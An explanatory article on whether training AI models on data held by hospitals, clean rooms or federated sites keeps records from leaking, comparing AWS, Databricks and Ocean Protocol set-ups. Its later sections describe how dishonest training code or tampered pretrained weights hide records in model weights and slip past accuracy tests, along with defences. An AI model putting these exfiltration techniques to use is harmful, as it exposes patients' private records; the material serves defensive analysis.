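# Does training on data without holding it keep the data from leaving?

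## How a party can train on data it never holds

Hospitals, statistical offices and companies hold large amounts of data useful for training AI models, but laws, contracts or caution keep them from handing it over. Under several arrangements, an outside party can instead send its training code to where the data is stored, have the code run there, and receive the trained model. The records stay in place, but the model may carry some of their content out because it was trained on them.

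Suppose a hospital holds 200,000 discharge notes, the short summaries that doctors write when a patient goes home. A software company has a program that can use such notes to train a language model, a system that continues text with the words most likely to follow. The company wants to sell the model as a drafting aid for doctors, but the hospital will not release the notes. The company therefore sends the program to the hospital, which runs it on its own computers. The company then collects the trained model, a file that contains several billion numbers and no notes.

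### What training puts into the weights

Those numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. The model is a neural network, a set of simple computing nodes arranged in layers. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes. The training program starts from more or less arbitrary values and feeds the network one example at a time. After each example, it measures how far the output is from the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

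A network with a single weight, currently 3, might estimate a patient's stay in days by multiplying the number of earlier admissions by that weight. A hypothetical patient, Ines Varga, had two earlier admissions and stayed ten days. The network's estimate is 6 days, which is 4 too low. The usual rule adds to the weight the error times the input times a small step size, here 0.1, so the new weight is 3 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 3.8. If Varga had stayed six days, the weight would not have changed. The finished weight is the starting value plus the sum of all such changes, each of which depends on a patient's record.

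Working backwards from the finished weight to one record is much harder. With one weight and 200,000 patients it is hopeless, because countless sets of patients would have produced the same number. Several billion weights can hold far more information about the records. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that starts from the weights alone and searches for the data that produced them. The worry behind it is similar to the hospital's, that someone with access to a medical device might rebuild the patient records used to train the model inside it.

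Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the common reply that weights hold only statistical patterns, but they argue that a pattern can be detailed enough to amount to a copy. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to give it out. The EDPB therefore tells national regulators to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

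### Four arrangements

The hospital's deal is one of four common set-ups. They differ in where the data is stored, who writes the code, who receives the weights and who checks what leaves.

| Arrangement | Where the data sits | Who writes the training code | Who receives the weights | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-to-data | On the owner's premises | The outside party, with the owner's approval | The outside party | Often nobody; the owner vets the code beforehand |
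| Data clean room | In a cloud service, which may pool or link several parties' data | A participant or the service's operator, within agreed limits | Depends on the product and the contract | Mostly automatic filters that the parties agree on |
| Trusted research environment | In a secure environment with its own staff | An approved researcher | The researcher, if staff release them | The environment's staff |
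| Federated learning | With each of several data holders | Usually the coordinator | The coordinator and usually all participants | Nobody, unless the participants add a check |

The hospital's arrangement is called compute-to-data. Ocean Protocol, a project that builds marketplaces for data, launched a product under that name in 2020. Its *Compute options* explains that the owner must list an algorithm as trusted before it can run on a dataset, though the owner can also enter a wildcard that admits every algorithm. The job then runs in an isolated container, a sealed-off software environment with access to that one dataset, and afterwards the user downloads the output and the logs. A developers' guide, *Compute-to-Data*, divides the process into five steps, none of which involves inspecting the output.

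When the project launched, its founder, Trent McConaghy, argued that this was safe because the computation is "sufficiently aggregating or anonymizing that the privacy risk is minimized" (Ocean Protocol, 2020). That is a fair assumption for an average over 200,000 patients, but for a file of several billion weights it is a guess about what training does, and none of the five steps tests it.

The United Nations (2023), in a guide to privacy technology for statistical offices, describes the same pattern without a marketplace. A telephone company runs a calculation for a statistical office and passes on only the result. The guide notes that the outside party has to reveal its method to the data holder and may not want to. Ocean Protocol has a private setting that lets an algorithm run in a job but prevents anyone from downloading it. With this setting, a data owner may end up approving code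 it cannot read.

Clean rooms began with a slightly different purpose, which was to let two or more companies analyse their data together. Mondaq's *FTC questions data clean room privacy promises*, a report on a post by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes them as cloud services with rules that limit how the data is used. Massey (2024), an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorts the technical rules into limits on what data may go in, on queries, and on results, such as returning only totals for groups of people. These limits suit advertising analytics, the most common use, where the result is typically a count or a list of matched customers. A rule about group totals does not obviously apply when the result is a trained model.

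*GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, by Reel, Cole and Jefferson, describes trusted research environments, where approved researchers work on linked records without names or other direct identifiers, for projects of public benefit. No file leaves until staff have checked it for anything that could identify a person. Staff developed these checks for tables and graphs, but even a simple model is usually too large for a person to look through.

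Federated learning spreads the training over many sites. A coordinator sends the current weights to, say, twenty hospitals. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends back the change in the weights. The coordinator then averages the changes and starts another round. No hospital sends a record, but the change it sends can reveal one. Anyone who sees the single weight go from 3 to 3.8, and who knows the step size and Varga's two earlier admissions, can solve 0.8 = 0.1 × (stay − 6) × 2 and find that Varga stayed ten days. Real updates mix many patients and many weights, so recovering a record is harder but sometimes still possible.

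The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warns in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) that an attacker might watch one participant's updates, follow the model as it changes over time, or manipulate the model. In its fuller guidance, *Federated learning*, the ICO suggests using cryptography to hide each site's contribution. This protects the updates, but the finished model is still shared, and the ICO says that federated learning by itself does not stop personal information from leaving in it.

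### How a record can come out of a model

Suppose one of the hospital's notes reads "Ines Varga, 47, acute porphyria, treated with hemin, two earlier admissions, ten days on the ward." Porphyria is a rare metabolic disease, and doctors give hemin for almost nothing else.

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized the note if someone could, by any means, reconstruct from its weights a near-exact copy of all or a substantial part of it. Memorization therefore happens during training, whether or not anybody ever asks for the note. They use "extraction" for getting the note out deliberately, as when an engineer at the company types "Ines Varga, 47," and the model continues with the diagnosis and the rest. If a doctor who is drafting something else gets Varga's note by accident, they call that "regurgitation."

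Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data, and it does not require the model to output any of that record. Somebody who has Varga's note, or knows enough to write a good imitation, compares the probability the model gives it with the probabilities it gives similar notes about invented patients. A large gap suggests that Varga's note was in the training data. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* (2025) points to cases where membership is itself the secret, so the attack can do harm even when the attacker already has the note. If every note came from an addiction clinic, for example, an attacker who learns that Varga's was among them also learns that she went there for addiction.

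Model inversion works back from a model's outputs or weights to the inputs, or to some attribute of a person. An acquaintance who knows Varga's name, age and length of stay, but not her illness, could try one diagnosis after another and keep the one to which the model gives the highest probability. (Some authors call this version attribute inference.)

How well these attempts work depends partly on access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs, normally through someone else's service, and the operator can log the queries, filter the replies or close the account. White-box access means holding the weights, which allows everything a black-box user can do, with no log or limit on queries. The holder can also read off exact probabilities and examine the weights directly. The EDPB recognizes both routes, saying that personal data may come straight from the relationships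 inside a model or from querying it. In the hospital's deal, the company has white-box access permanently, because the hospital cannot recall a file once the company has copied it.

### What isolation and encryption protect

Sellers of these arrangements often emphasize the security of the computation, which relies on serious techniques. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input hidden from the others. The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* defines a trusted execution environment as a secure area within a processor, isolated from the main processing environment. Such hardware can usually also prove which program ran, so the hospital would know that the company had not swapped in another one.

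The United Nations guide classes all of these under input privacy, which concerns who can see the data during a calculation. Output privacy concerns what somebody can work out from the result. It needs other methods, because encrypted computation is meant to give the same answer as ordinary computation, apart from small rounding differences. If the hospital trained the model under perfect encryption and then decrypted the weights for the company, the company would hold essentially the same weights as if the hospital had trained in the open, and those weights would reveal just as much about Varga. A container with no network connection has the same limit. It stops the program from sending the notes anywhere else, but the program can still put them into the one file that it has permission to write.

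The protection that a sealed computation gives depends heavily on what the parties allow out of it. Microsoft describes a service by the company BeeKeeperAI in which a hospital's records and an outside developer's algorithm, both encrypted, are brought together inside a secure enclave. Only a report on the algorithm's performance leaves, with the hospital's approval. Microsoft's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with Zero Trust technology* reports that in a 2021 demonstration, the developer could not see the data and the data holders could not see the model. But the developer brought a finished model to be tested, and a short report on its performance has little room for patient records. If the same enclave trained a model and released the weights, the computation would be just as well sealed, but the weights could reveal more about the records than a short report could.

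An owner can also remove private details from the data before training starts. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* recommends this and describes it as often the simplest option, because a model cannot store what it never received. The United Nations guide is more doubtful about relying on it, since outsiders can often link the remaining details to other sources. Without the name, Varga's note still describes a 47-year-old woman with porphyria who spent ten days in a particular hospital, and there may be only one person who fits that description.

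### Records and what the records teach

Everything so far has been about Varga's note getting out, but the company wanted a model that can draft discharge notes, not the note itself. That ability also came from the hospital's records, and it too leaves in the weights.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine training the model twice, once with Varga's note and once without it. Anything about her that can be learned only from the first model came from her record. Differential privacy limits this difference by setting a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change a result. But if a few hundred other notes also mention hemin, both models would connect the drug with porphyria, and a neighbour who knows that Varga received hemin could guess her illness with either of them. He could do the same for a patient at another hospital, whose notes the program never used. The EDPB observes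 that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw conclusions about people who were not in the data. In this case medical knowledge leaves, and protections for single records are not meant to prevent that.

Memorizing data and learning general patterns are not always distinct. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, cites work in which a model could learn certain tasks only by memorizing parts of its data, though it notes that people often teach the two as opposites. This can happen with rare cases. If Varga's is the only porphyria note among the 200,000, then what the model can learn about porphyria from these notes is more or less the same as what it stores about Varga, and a method that removes one will tend to remove the other.

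Owners also differ in which of the two they need to keep. The hospital wants to contain the notes but is willing to let the drafting ability go, since it agreed to supply that. A drug company might not mind much if one anonymous measurement from its trials became public, but mind a great deal if a competitor got a model that predicts which compounds work. A laboratory with data on dangerous viruses may have no personal records to protect. Even if it searched a model's weights for memorized entries and found none, it would still have to find out what the model can help someone do.

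## Commercial data clean rooms: who receives the trained model

In the hospital's deal, both sides knew from the start that the company would receive the weights. A single commercial clean room product can send the finished model to the party that wrote the code, the party that supplied the data, or nobody, depending on settings the parties choose before training starts.

### A training job in AWS Clean Rooms ML

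Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, added custom model training to its clean rooms in November 2024. AWS (2024) gives the example of an advertiser that brings its own model and data and invites publishers to add their own data. The hospital and the software company could use the service in the same way, with the company as the "model provider" and the hospital as a "data provider." Other hospitals could join, since AWS allows up to five participants.

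The user guide from AWS describes a job that runs roughly like this:

1. One party creates a collaboration, the shared space for the project. It decides which member may receive the trained model and which may receive inference results, meaning the model's answers on new data. Nobody can change this later.
2. The company packs its training program into a container image, a file with the program and everything it needs to run, and adds it to the collaboration. The company also writes the privacy policy that goes with the program, which limits what may leave and who may read the logs.
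3. The hospital registers its table of notes and adds a rule that lets the company's program use it.
4. A member writes a query that selects the training records, and then starts the training. The selected records stay inside the collaboration.
5. A member can start an export job, which sends the model to a member with the ability to receive it. Alternatively, the model stays inside and members run it there.

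The hospital does not see the company's program, while the company never sees the notes. AWS's *IAM behaviors for Clean Rooms ML Custom Models* states that the service also hides the hyperparameters (training settings such as the step size) from other members. So unless the company shows its code another way, the hospital approves a program it cannot read, under export limits that the company drafted. If the hospital dislikes the limits, it can keep the job from running on its data by withholding its rule.

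### What the limits apply to

AWS's *create-configured-model-algorithm-association*, the reference page for the command that adds a program to a collaboration, lists what the model provider can set.

| What may leave | What the model provider can set |
|---|---|
| Model files and other output files | Which of the two kinds may leave, and a maximum size between 0.01 and 10 GB |
| Logs | Which members may read them, in full or as error summaries, and whether to black out personal details, numbers or chosen patterns |
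| Training metrics, such as the error after each round | How much noise to add: none, low, medium or high |
| Inference results | A maximum size between 0.01 and 50 GB |

The controls on logs matter because an error message can leak data by quoting the value that caused the error. For example, a program that expects a number and receives "acute porphyria" may print those words into a log that the company reads. Since September 2025, members can agree to share only short error summaries with such details redacted (AWS, 2025).

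For the model itself, the settings cover only file type and size. The service does not send an export larger than the cap, but this does little to stop records from leaving in the weights. At two bytes per weight, 10 GB holds five billion weights, about the size of the company's drafting model. If each of the hospital's 200,000 notes has 2,000 characters, they take up 0.4 GB in total. Even the smallest cap that AWS offers leaves room for 5,000 complete notes. Hostile code could put notes in the weights deliberately, and ordinary training can store some unintentionally, but none of the settings checks for either.

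The defaults restrict access to the data more tightly than they restrict what programs can output. No program can use the hospital's table until the hospital allows it. But the privacy policy is an optional field in AWS's *CreateConfiguredModelAlgorithmAssociation*, which does not state what applies to exports if the model provider omits the policy. If the policy covers exports, it must name the permitted files and a maximum size. Adding noise to the metrics and redacting the logs are optional.

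The hospital can also weaken its own control over which code goes in. Nobody can edit a program once the company adds it to a collaboration, so every new version needs a new approval. AWS recommends that data providers avoid these repeated approvals by using a wildcard during the first few rounds of development. A hospital that does this approves code the company has not written yet, along with the export limits attached to each future version.

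In *Considerations and limitations*, AWS tells users to assume that their partners are trying to extract data about individuals and may be colluding to do it. But the defences on that page are for database queries, where someone could ask for the total salary of a department, then for the total without Jane, and subtract to find her salary. AWS recommends differential privacy against this and offers it for queries. The settings for a custom training job add noise only to the metrics. AWS leaves it to the customer to judge the risk that someone could be re-identified, and for sensitive data it recommends legal agreements and audits in addition to the technical controls.

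### What changes with the receiver

If the company receives the model, it has the same permanent white-box access as in the original deal. Any active member can delete the service's copy of the model, but not the exported copy. If the company receives only inference results, it is closer to a black-box user, and deleting the model ends its access. If only the hospital receives the model, the notes have not reached anyone new, even if the weights contain all of them. The company then has no product to sell unless the hospital is the customer.

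An older AWS service for advertising avoids the problem by choosing the receiver differently. One party, say a publisher, has records of a large audience, and an advertiser has a small sample of its customers. AWS trains its own model on the publisher's records and uses it to find people who resemble the sample. The resulting list goes to the publisher and never to the advertiser, so it contains only people whose records the receiver already had. (The publisher does learn which of its users resemble the advertiser's customers.)

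Databricks, a data and AI company, applies the same idea to health records. Gaekwad, in *Privacy-centric collaboration on AI with Databricks Clean Rooms*, describes two departments of a healthcare provider that want a model to predict which patients will be readmitted. The data owner puts the patient records into a clean room with restricted internet access. A machine learning expert, who can see the column names but not the records, writes the training code and packages it in a private library. The expert adds a notebook, a short script that calls the library. The data owner cannot inspect the library, but runs the notebook and receives the model.

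Gaekwad argues that the data owner can make sure the library does not reveal the data to the expert, because the owner runs the notebook. However, the owner cannot tell what a program has written into its output just by running it, and the expert can change the library at any time. Databricks requires every collaborator except the uploader to approve a notebook, but this notebook mostly calls code that the owner cannot open. The data is protected because the model goes to the owner, so any patient records the library hid in it would return to the department that supplied them. Gaekwad also mentions that the owner may share the model with others for further analysis, which would remove that protection if the expert were one of them.

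Databricks originally let a party run a notebook only if another party had written it, and clicking "run" counted as approval. It now also lets a party run its own notebook once the others explicitly agree. Databricks says output tables go to whoever runs the notebook, so the author of the code can now receive the results. A data owner used to the earlier arrangement might approve such a run without noticing that the output will go to the author instead.

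Snowflake, another cloud data company, advertises clean-room training that keeps an advertiser's model code "invisible to the data providers." The providers approve each type of job.

### Buying a model on Ocean Protocol

A buyer on Ocean's marketplace can normally take away the weights of a model trained on a seller's data. Ocean Protocol's *Compute-to-Data in Ocean Market* says sellers can earn money from the "OUTPUT of compute jobs" on their data, and the output of a training job is a model. The developers' guide describes calculating the average age of a group of patients and developing an AI model as uses of the same mechanism.

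Sellers on Ocean Protocol do their checks before a job runs. As on AWS, access is closed by default, and no algorithm can run on a dataset whose list of trusted algorithms is empty. The seller can approve particular algorithms or particular publishers. The seller might be able to read an algorithm and test it on invented records first, but if it is private, the seller may have only the publisher's reputation to go on. Approving a publisher is more like using AWS's wildcard, because the approval can cover algorithms the publisher has not written yet. A seller who wants to sell averages but not models has to enforce that by choosing which algorithms to approve.

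### The dispute about defaults

Staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in November 2024 that most clean-room services do not preserve privacy by default. The staff said many services start by giving both parties full access to all the data, and each company has to set up every restriction itself, so one mistake can have serious consequences. They also warned that companies can use a clean room to find and buy exactly the records they need to complete their profiles of people. Using a clean room does not make an illegal disclosure legal.

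Two months earlier, Massey had argued that clean rooms can greatly reduce the risks of sharing data if the parties configure them well. He rated clean rooms that rely on contracts alone as high-risk at best, those that also filter what goes in and out as moderate-risk at best, and some more specialized designs as low-risk.

The FTC staff and Massey disagree less than their tone suggests. The staff accept that well-designed and well-monitored restrictions can limit disclosure, and Massey agrees that the name "clean room" guarantees nothing. They differ mainly in how much effort they expect companies to make. The AWS training service is stricter than the default the staff describe, because its tables start closed. But the FTC and Massey texts are mainly about companies matching and exchanging customer records, not about exported models.

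### Training on generated records

In November 2025, AWS added an option for the parties to train on a synthetic dataset (AWS, 2025). The service generates a table of artificial records with statistics similar to the real ones, and the training code has no access to the real records.

Suppose the hospital has a table with each patient's age, drug, number of earlier admissions, and whether the patient came back within a month. The parties want to predict the last column. AWS first trains its own model on the real table, limiting the model's capacity so that it is less likely to memorize individuals. AWS then builds new rows by drawing real values for the other columns and using its model to fill in the last one, with some noise. One generated row might combine Varga's hemin with a nine-year-old's age and a third patient's four admissions.

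The company's code receives only the generated table, never Varga's row, so it cannot store the row in the weights, by accident or on purpose. Whoever receives the weights can therefore learn no more about the patients than the table would reveal. The table is also much easier to inspect than several billion weights.

However, the values in the synthetic table are real. AWS's *Considerations for synthetic data generation* says that generating it "irreversibly de-identifies" the people in the original data. That is a strong claim, since the table may contain any value from the original. The same page warns that some generated rows can look identical to real ones if the original has similar rows. If the hospital left a column of names in the original, real names would appear in the result, so AWS advises owners to remove direct identifiers first.

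The option can also make the company's model less accurate. That model learns the last column from AWS's model, so it cannot learn a pattern that AWS's model missed. Drawing each column separately also breaks the links between columns, so the company's model trains partly on patients who could not exist, such as a nine-year-old on a drug for dementia. AWS says the data works best for sorting cases into two to five classes, and that models predicting a quantity, such as length of stay, may be inaccurate. The option does not support text, so the hospital could not use it to train the drafting model.

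How much privacy remains depends on two thresholds set by the owners and described in AWS's *MLSyntheticDataParameters*. One is epsilon, which sets the strength of a differential privacy guarantee. It can range from 0.0001 to 10, and smaller values give more privacy but less useful data. As AWS describes the method, the noise goes into the predicted column, so epsilon cannot protect the other columns. If only Varga received hemin, for example, the word can appear in the generated table only if her record was in the original.

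The other threshold is for a simulated membership inference attack. The service keeps 5% of the real records out of the process and tests how well an attacker could tell them from the records it used. A score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing. The service withholds the dataset if the score is above the owners' limit, but owners may set that limit as high as 1, which would allow any dataset to pass. Even when the overall score is low, one unusual patient can still be easy to spot.

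A different generator might invent values instead of drawing real ones, and would then have different weaknesses, so an owner can learn little from the label "synthetic" without knowing how the data was made. AWS's version is meant to preserve the relationship between the predicted column and the others. That suits a hospital that wants to hide its patients' identities but share the patterns in their records, but a drug company that wants to keep secret which compounds work would reveal that in the generated table.

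## When the outside party writes the training code

In the hospital's deal, the software company writes the program that runs on the notes, and it could write that program to store notes in the model. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) tested how much data a dishonest programmer could get out this way.

In this setup, the outside party supplies the training code but sees neither the data nor the progress of the training. The code cannot communicate with anyone while it runs, and the data owner wipes the environment afterwards. The owner also tests the model on records kept out of the training and rejects it if it does badly. If the model passes, the outside party receives its weights or, in a harder version, only the right to query it.

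Companies already offered something close to this in 2017. Algorithmia, an online marketplace, let developers sell training programs without showing the source code. It warned customers who worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access, but that doesn't stop a program from writing their data into the model.

### Spare room in the weights

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits (zeros and ones), usually 16 or 32. Most models can work with much less precision, and ordinary training does not fill the remaining space with information about the data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models store by training small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them if it has stored them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the size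 of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, based on this study and an earlier one.

Ordinary training fills the rest of the space with digits that hardly matter, but a program that controls the weights can store other data there, including the training records.

One of the models that Song and colleagues trained sorts messages from 20 online discussion groups by topic. It has 2.6 million weights of 32 bits each, about 10 MB in total. The messages it trained on take up about 22 MB, too much to fit in the weights uncompressed. But the training code could overwrite 22 of the 32 bits in each weight before the model's accuracy suffered. That left room for 57 million bits, or about 7 MB, which was enough to store 70% of the messages in compressed form.

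The hospital is in a worse position, because language models are so large compared with text records. Its 200,000 notes take up 0.4 GB, while the company's model takes up 10 GB. The model has five billion weights of 16 bits each, and storing the notes uncompressed would use 0.64 bits per weight. A real collection could also fit. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, with identifying details removed. If these average 10,000 characters each (a guess), they take up 3.3 GB, a third of the model file.

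In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) studied medical data lakes, which are secure stores where outside researchers train models on hospital data and then ask to export the models. Although images take up a lot of room, they estimate that a 300 MB model could carry out at least a hundred heavily compressed scans. That is a small part of a large hospital's archive, but it would still leak patients' data.

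### Why accuracy tests miss it

A topic classifier with 70% of its 10,000-document training set hidden in its weights classified 80.60% of new messages correctly, compared with 80.58% for the same model without the hidden documents. The outside party needed the weights to extract the documents, but recovered them without errors.

Song and colleagues also tried the harder version, in which the code's author can only send queries to the trained model. They trained a model to tell whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, so each answer reveals one bit. The dishonest code had also taught the model to answer certain prepared queries with pieces of the training photographs. Each small grey image took 10,000 of these queries to rebuild, and with 170,000 the code's author could recover 17 complete faces. The model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%. Seventeen faces is a tiny share of the 57,000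 photographs in the training set, but Song and colleagues point out that in medicine even one recovered record would be a serious breach.

A model with hidden records can pass an accuracy test as easily as one without them. The test counts the model's right answers on new records, and hidden records hardly affect those answers because they sit in spare parts of the weights or come out only in reply to queries that no tester would think to send. Owners often also compare accuracy on the training records with accuracy on new ones, since a large gap suggests that a model has memorized its data. That comparison did not reveal the hidden records in these models either.

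Some models lose more accuracy. When Song and colleagues hid 44 images in a face-recognition model so that they could be recovered by querying it, its accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. But the hospital would only notice such a loss if it knew how accurate a model trained by an honest program would be, and it may have no program except the company's. A dishonest programmer can also reduce the loss by hiding less data in the model.

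Later work increased the amount of data that could be taken out. Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, showed that tens of thousands of training images could leave inside working image classifiers. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, reported near-lossless recovery, even after the weights were compressed in common ways. They named clean rooms and trusted research environments among the places where this could happen.

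All of this requires somebody to act dishonestly. Models also memorize some of their training data when everyone is honest, but then nobody chooses which records. The hospital may have good reason to trust the company, and Li and colleagues recommend checking users' identity and honesty as one of several defences. The technical defences matter when the hospital lacks that trust, or when someone has tampered with an honest company's code.

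### Defences that need readable code

The hospital could write the training code itself, but it would need staff who can do that, and the company would have to explain its method. The hospital would still depend on other people's software, because almost all training programs use shared libraries. Song and colleagues note that attackers can compromise the repositories that distribute these libraries.

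Tampered starting weights can also expose the training data. A hospital that wants a language model with five billion weights would probably start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from general text, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on its own notes. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that someone who tampers with the pretrained model can make it capture individual records during fine-tuning, even if the hospital's own code is not malicious. With access to the finished weights, they reconstructed dozens of training examples from image and text models. With queries alone, they recovered whole records only from simple models, but they could tell with certainty whether a given record had been in the training data.

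Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), recommends that users check pretrained models at least as carefully as the rest of the training process. In the short term, it recommends that developers publish checksums, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum changes, so the hospital could use the checksum to confirm that it has the file the developer released. A matching checksum doesn't help if the company is the developer and is dishonest, so the hospital would do better to choose a base model from someone with no interest in its notes.

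Alternatively, the company writes the code and the hospital reviews it. Song and colleagues advise data owners to demand to see the code and understand what it does, but warn that reading it may not be enough, because harmful steps can resemble standard machine-learning practice. Li and colleagues note that review takes time and expertise that data owners often lack. Secure hardware can prove which program ran, but that proof is of little use unless someone the hospital trusts has read the program.

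The data holder can't review the training code if the outside party keeps it secret, as AWS, Databricks and Ocean Protocol allow. Differential privacy has a similar weakness, because it relies on noise added during training, and a dishonest outside party can write code that leaves the noise out.

### Retraining before release

If the company discloses its model's design, the hospital can discard the company's version, along with anything hidden in its weights, and train a new one from fresh starting weights with code it trusts. But the hospital then pays for the whole training a second time, and by that point it has more or less written its own training code.

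A less demanding option is for the owner to run only the last part of the training. Li and colleagues propose that the owner collect the code for the model and for its loss function, the formula that measures the model's error during training. The owner checks that this formula matches the stated task, then continues the training until every weight has changed. If some weights stay the same, the owner holds the model back and asks the user why. This requires much less reading than a full review, but the owner still has to see how the model is built and what it is trained to do, neither of which the hospital would see on AWS.

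Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, tested several kinds of retraining on models that carried hidden medical images. Their own method changes the first layers up to a hundred times faster than the last, because they expected the hidden data to be mostly in the early layers and the skills for the task mostly in the later ones.

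The table shows how well retraining worked against the method of Amit and colleagues. Similarity is how closely the recovered images match the originals, and 100 means a perfect copy. For the task score, 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Images | Similarity without retraining | Similarity after ordinary retraining | Similarity after the new method | Task score before the new method | Task score after |
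|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, very small | 95.6 | 73.2 | 11.5 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 85.4 | 61.1 | 20.7 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| Chest X-rays, larger | 71.2 | 54.2 | 13.3 | 49.7 | 66.2 |

Ordinary retraining left much of each image in place, while the new method left almost nothing useful. A classifier trained on the stolen skin images scored 81.7 before retraining with the new method and 51.1 after it. The task scores for the X-rays rose because the hidden images had been interfering with the task. With the larger X-rays, the hidden images had reduced the model to guessing, so a simple accuracy test would have exposed the theft in that case.

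Every kind of retraining destroyed the images hidden by a version of the attack by Li and colleagues. But on the larger X-rays, the new method also made the model useless, and further training did not fix it. Thellier and colleagues suspect that network's design made it more sensitive to disruption. They advise owners to watch the model's performance as they retrain.

These results are encouraging, but the tests used image classifiers much smaller than the hospital's language model, and attackers who did not expect the defence. In preliminary tests, Thellier and colleagues found that an attacker who prepared for retraining could probably recover better images. Retraining is also meant to keep what the model has learned, so it does not help a drug company whose secret is which compounds work.

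### Defences that work on a secret program

Some defences need only the finished model file. The owner can replace the least significant bits of every weight with random bits. Song and colleagues recommend this against one of their methods because it erases anything stored in those bits without hurting accuracy, but their other methods do not use those bits. The owner can also look for unusual patterns in the weights. Several of the models with hidden data had such patterns, but one kind had no visible difference from a normal model. This check also requires knowing what normal weights look like for that model, which is difficult if its design is secret.

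Li and colleagues added stronger random noise to entire weights, not just their lowest bits, and found that a little of it made the hidden scans unreadable. They then stored the scans in a form that resists noise better but takes 30 to 40 times as much space. The owner could destroy these scans only by adding so much noise that the model worked badly. Even so, the noise greatly reduced how much could be stolen, since a 626 MB model could now carry only 4 CT scans or 42 MRI scans.

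A reduction of that size might not be enough for text. Suppose the hospital's notes also took 40 times as much space in a noise-proof form, and the company's program used half of the 10 GB file. The file would still have room for about 60,000 notes.

A limit on file size has the same problem. Song and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and found that the smaller ones did the main task about as well but held less hidden data, so it makes sense to release the smallest model that does the job. But even if the hospital stored each of the five billion weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the file would still be 2.5 GB, six times the size of the notes. A limit low enough to prevent the file from holding the notes would probably also rule out any useful language model.

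Training on generated records also works against secret code, but AWS does not offer it for text such as discharge notes.

### Queries only

The owner can also keep the weights and let the company send queries. This reduces how much data can leak, whether or not the code is secret. Song and colleagues needed 170,000 queries to recover 17 faces from a model that gives one-bit answers, but they recovered most of a dataset at once from the topic classifier's weights. The owner can also cap the number of queries.

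A cap would help the hospital much less, because its model answers in text. A single reply of 2,000 characters can hold a complete discharge note, so a cap that would protect the faces might let out thousands of notes. Who else can use the model also matters, because if the hospital offers it to the public through an app, whoever wrote the code can sign up as an ordinary customer.

*Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for training with code that has to stay secret. Song and Shmatikov, two of the people who had demonstrated the attack, helped design the system. The service provider's code runs inside secure hardware, in a sandbox that controls everything the code can send or receive. The data owner can check the sandbox and the standard training software around it, but not the provider's code.

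Hunt and colleagues accepted that this does not stop a program written in bad faith from producing a model that leaks, and they knew of no general remedy. They instead restrict who can use the model. It stays on the provider's computers, in secure hardware that the provider has no key to, and only the party whose data trained it can send queries or see the answers. If the hospital and the company used this system, only the hospital could retrieve any notes hidden in the model. The company could charge the hospital for using the model, but could not take it to a second hospital.

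## Books recovered from ordinary language models

Language models also store some of their training text even when everyone involved is honest. Researchers have studied this most closely using published books, because anyone can compare a model's output with the printed text, whereas nobody outside the hospital could do that with discharge notes.

### Why training stores some passages word for word

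A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next in the text more likely. When the program reaches "acute porphyria, treated with" in Varga's note, it makes "hemin" a little more likely to come next.

Many of these weight changes also help with other texts, since any note about porphyria may mention hemin. But Varga's ten-day stay can't be predicted from a general pattern, so the model can get that detail reliably right only by storing something specific to her note. One pass over the note shifts the weights slightly in that direction, and thousands of other notes then shift them elsewhere. If the same note appears fifty times, the program makes much the same correction fifty times, and the model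 may become able to continue the note word for word.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia, a family of research models, was more likely to produce a phone number from its training data the more often that number occurred there.

Larger models also store more of the same data. Hayes and colleagues tested three Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the energy company Enron's emails, which are part of the models' training data. The model with 1 billion weights reproduced 0.76% of the passages, the one with 2.8 billion reproduced 1.3%, and the one with 12 billion reproduced 3.07%.

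Training on the same data several times has much the same effect as repeating text within the data. When Morris and colleagues trained a small model on 8 million random strings, it had not reached its storage capacity after about 250 passes. It stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller sets, whose strings appeared more often during training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

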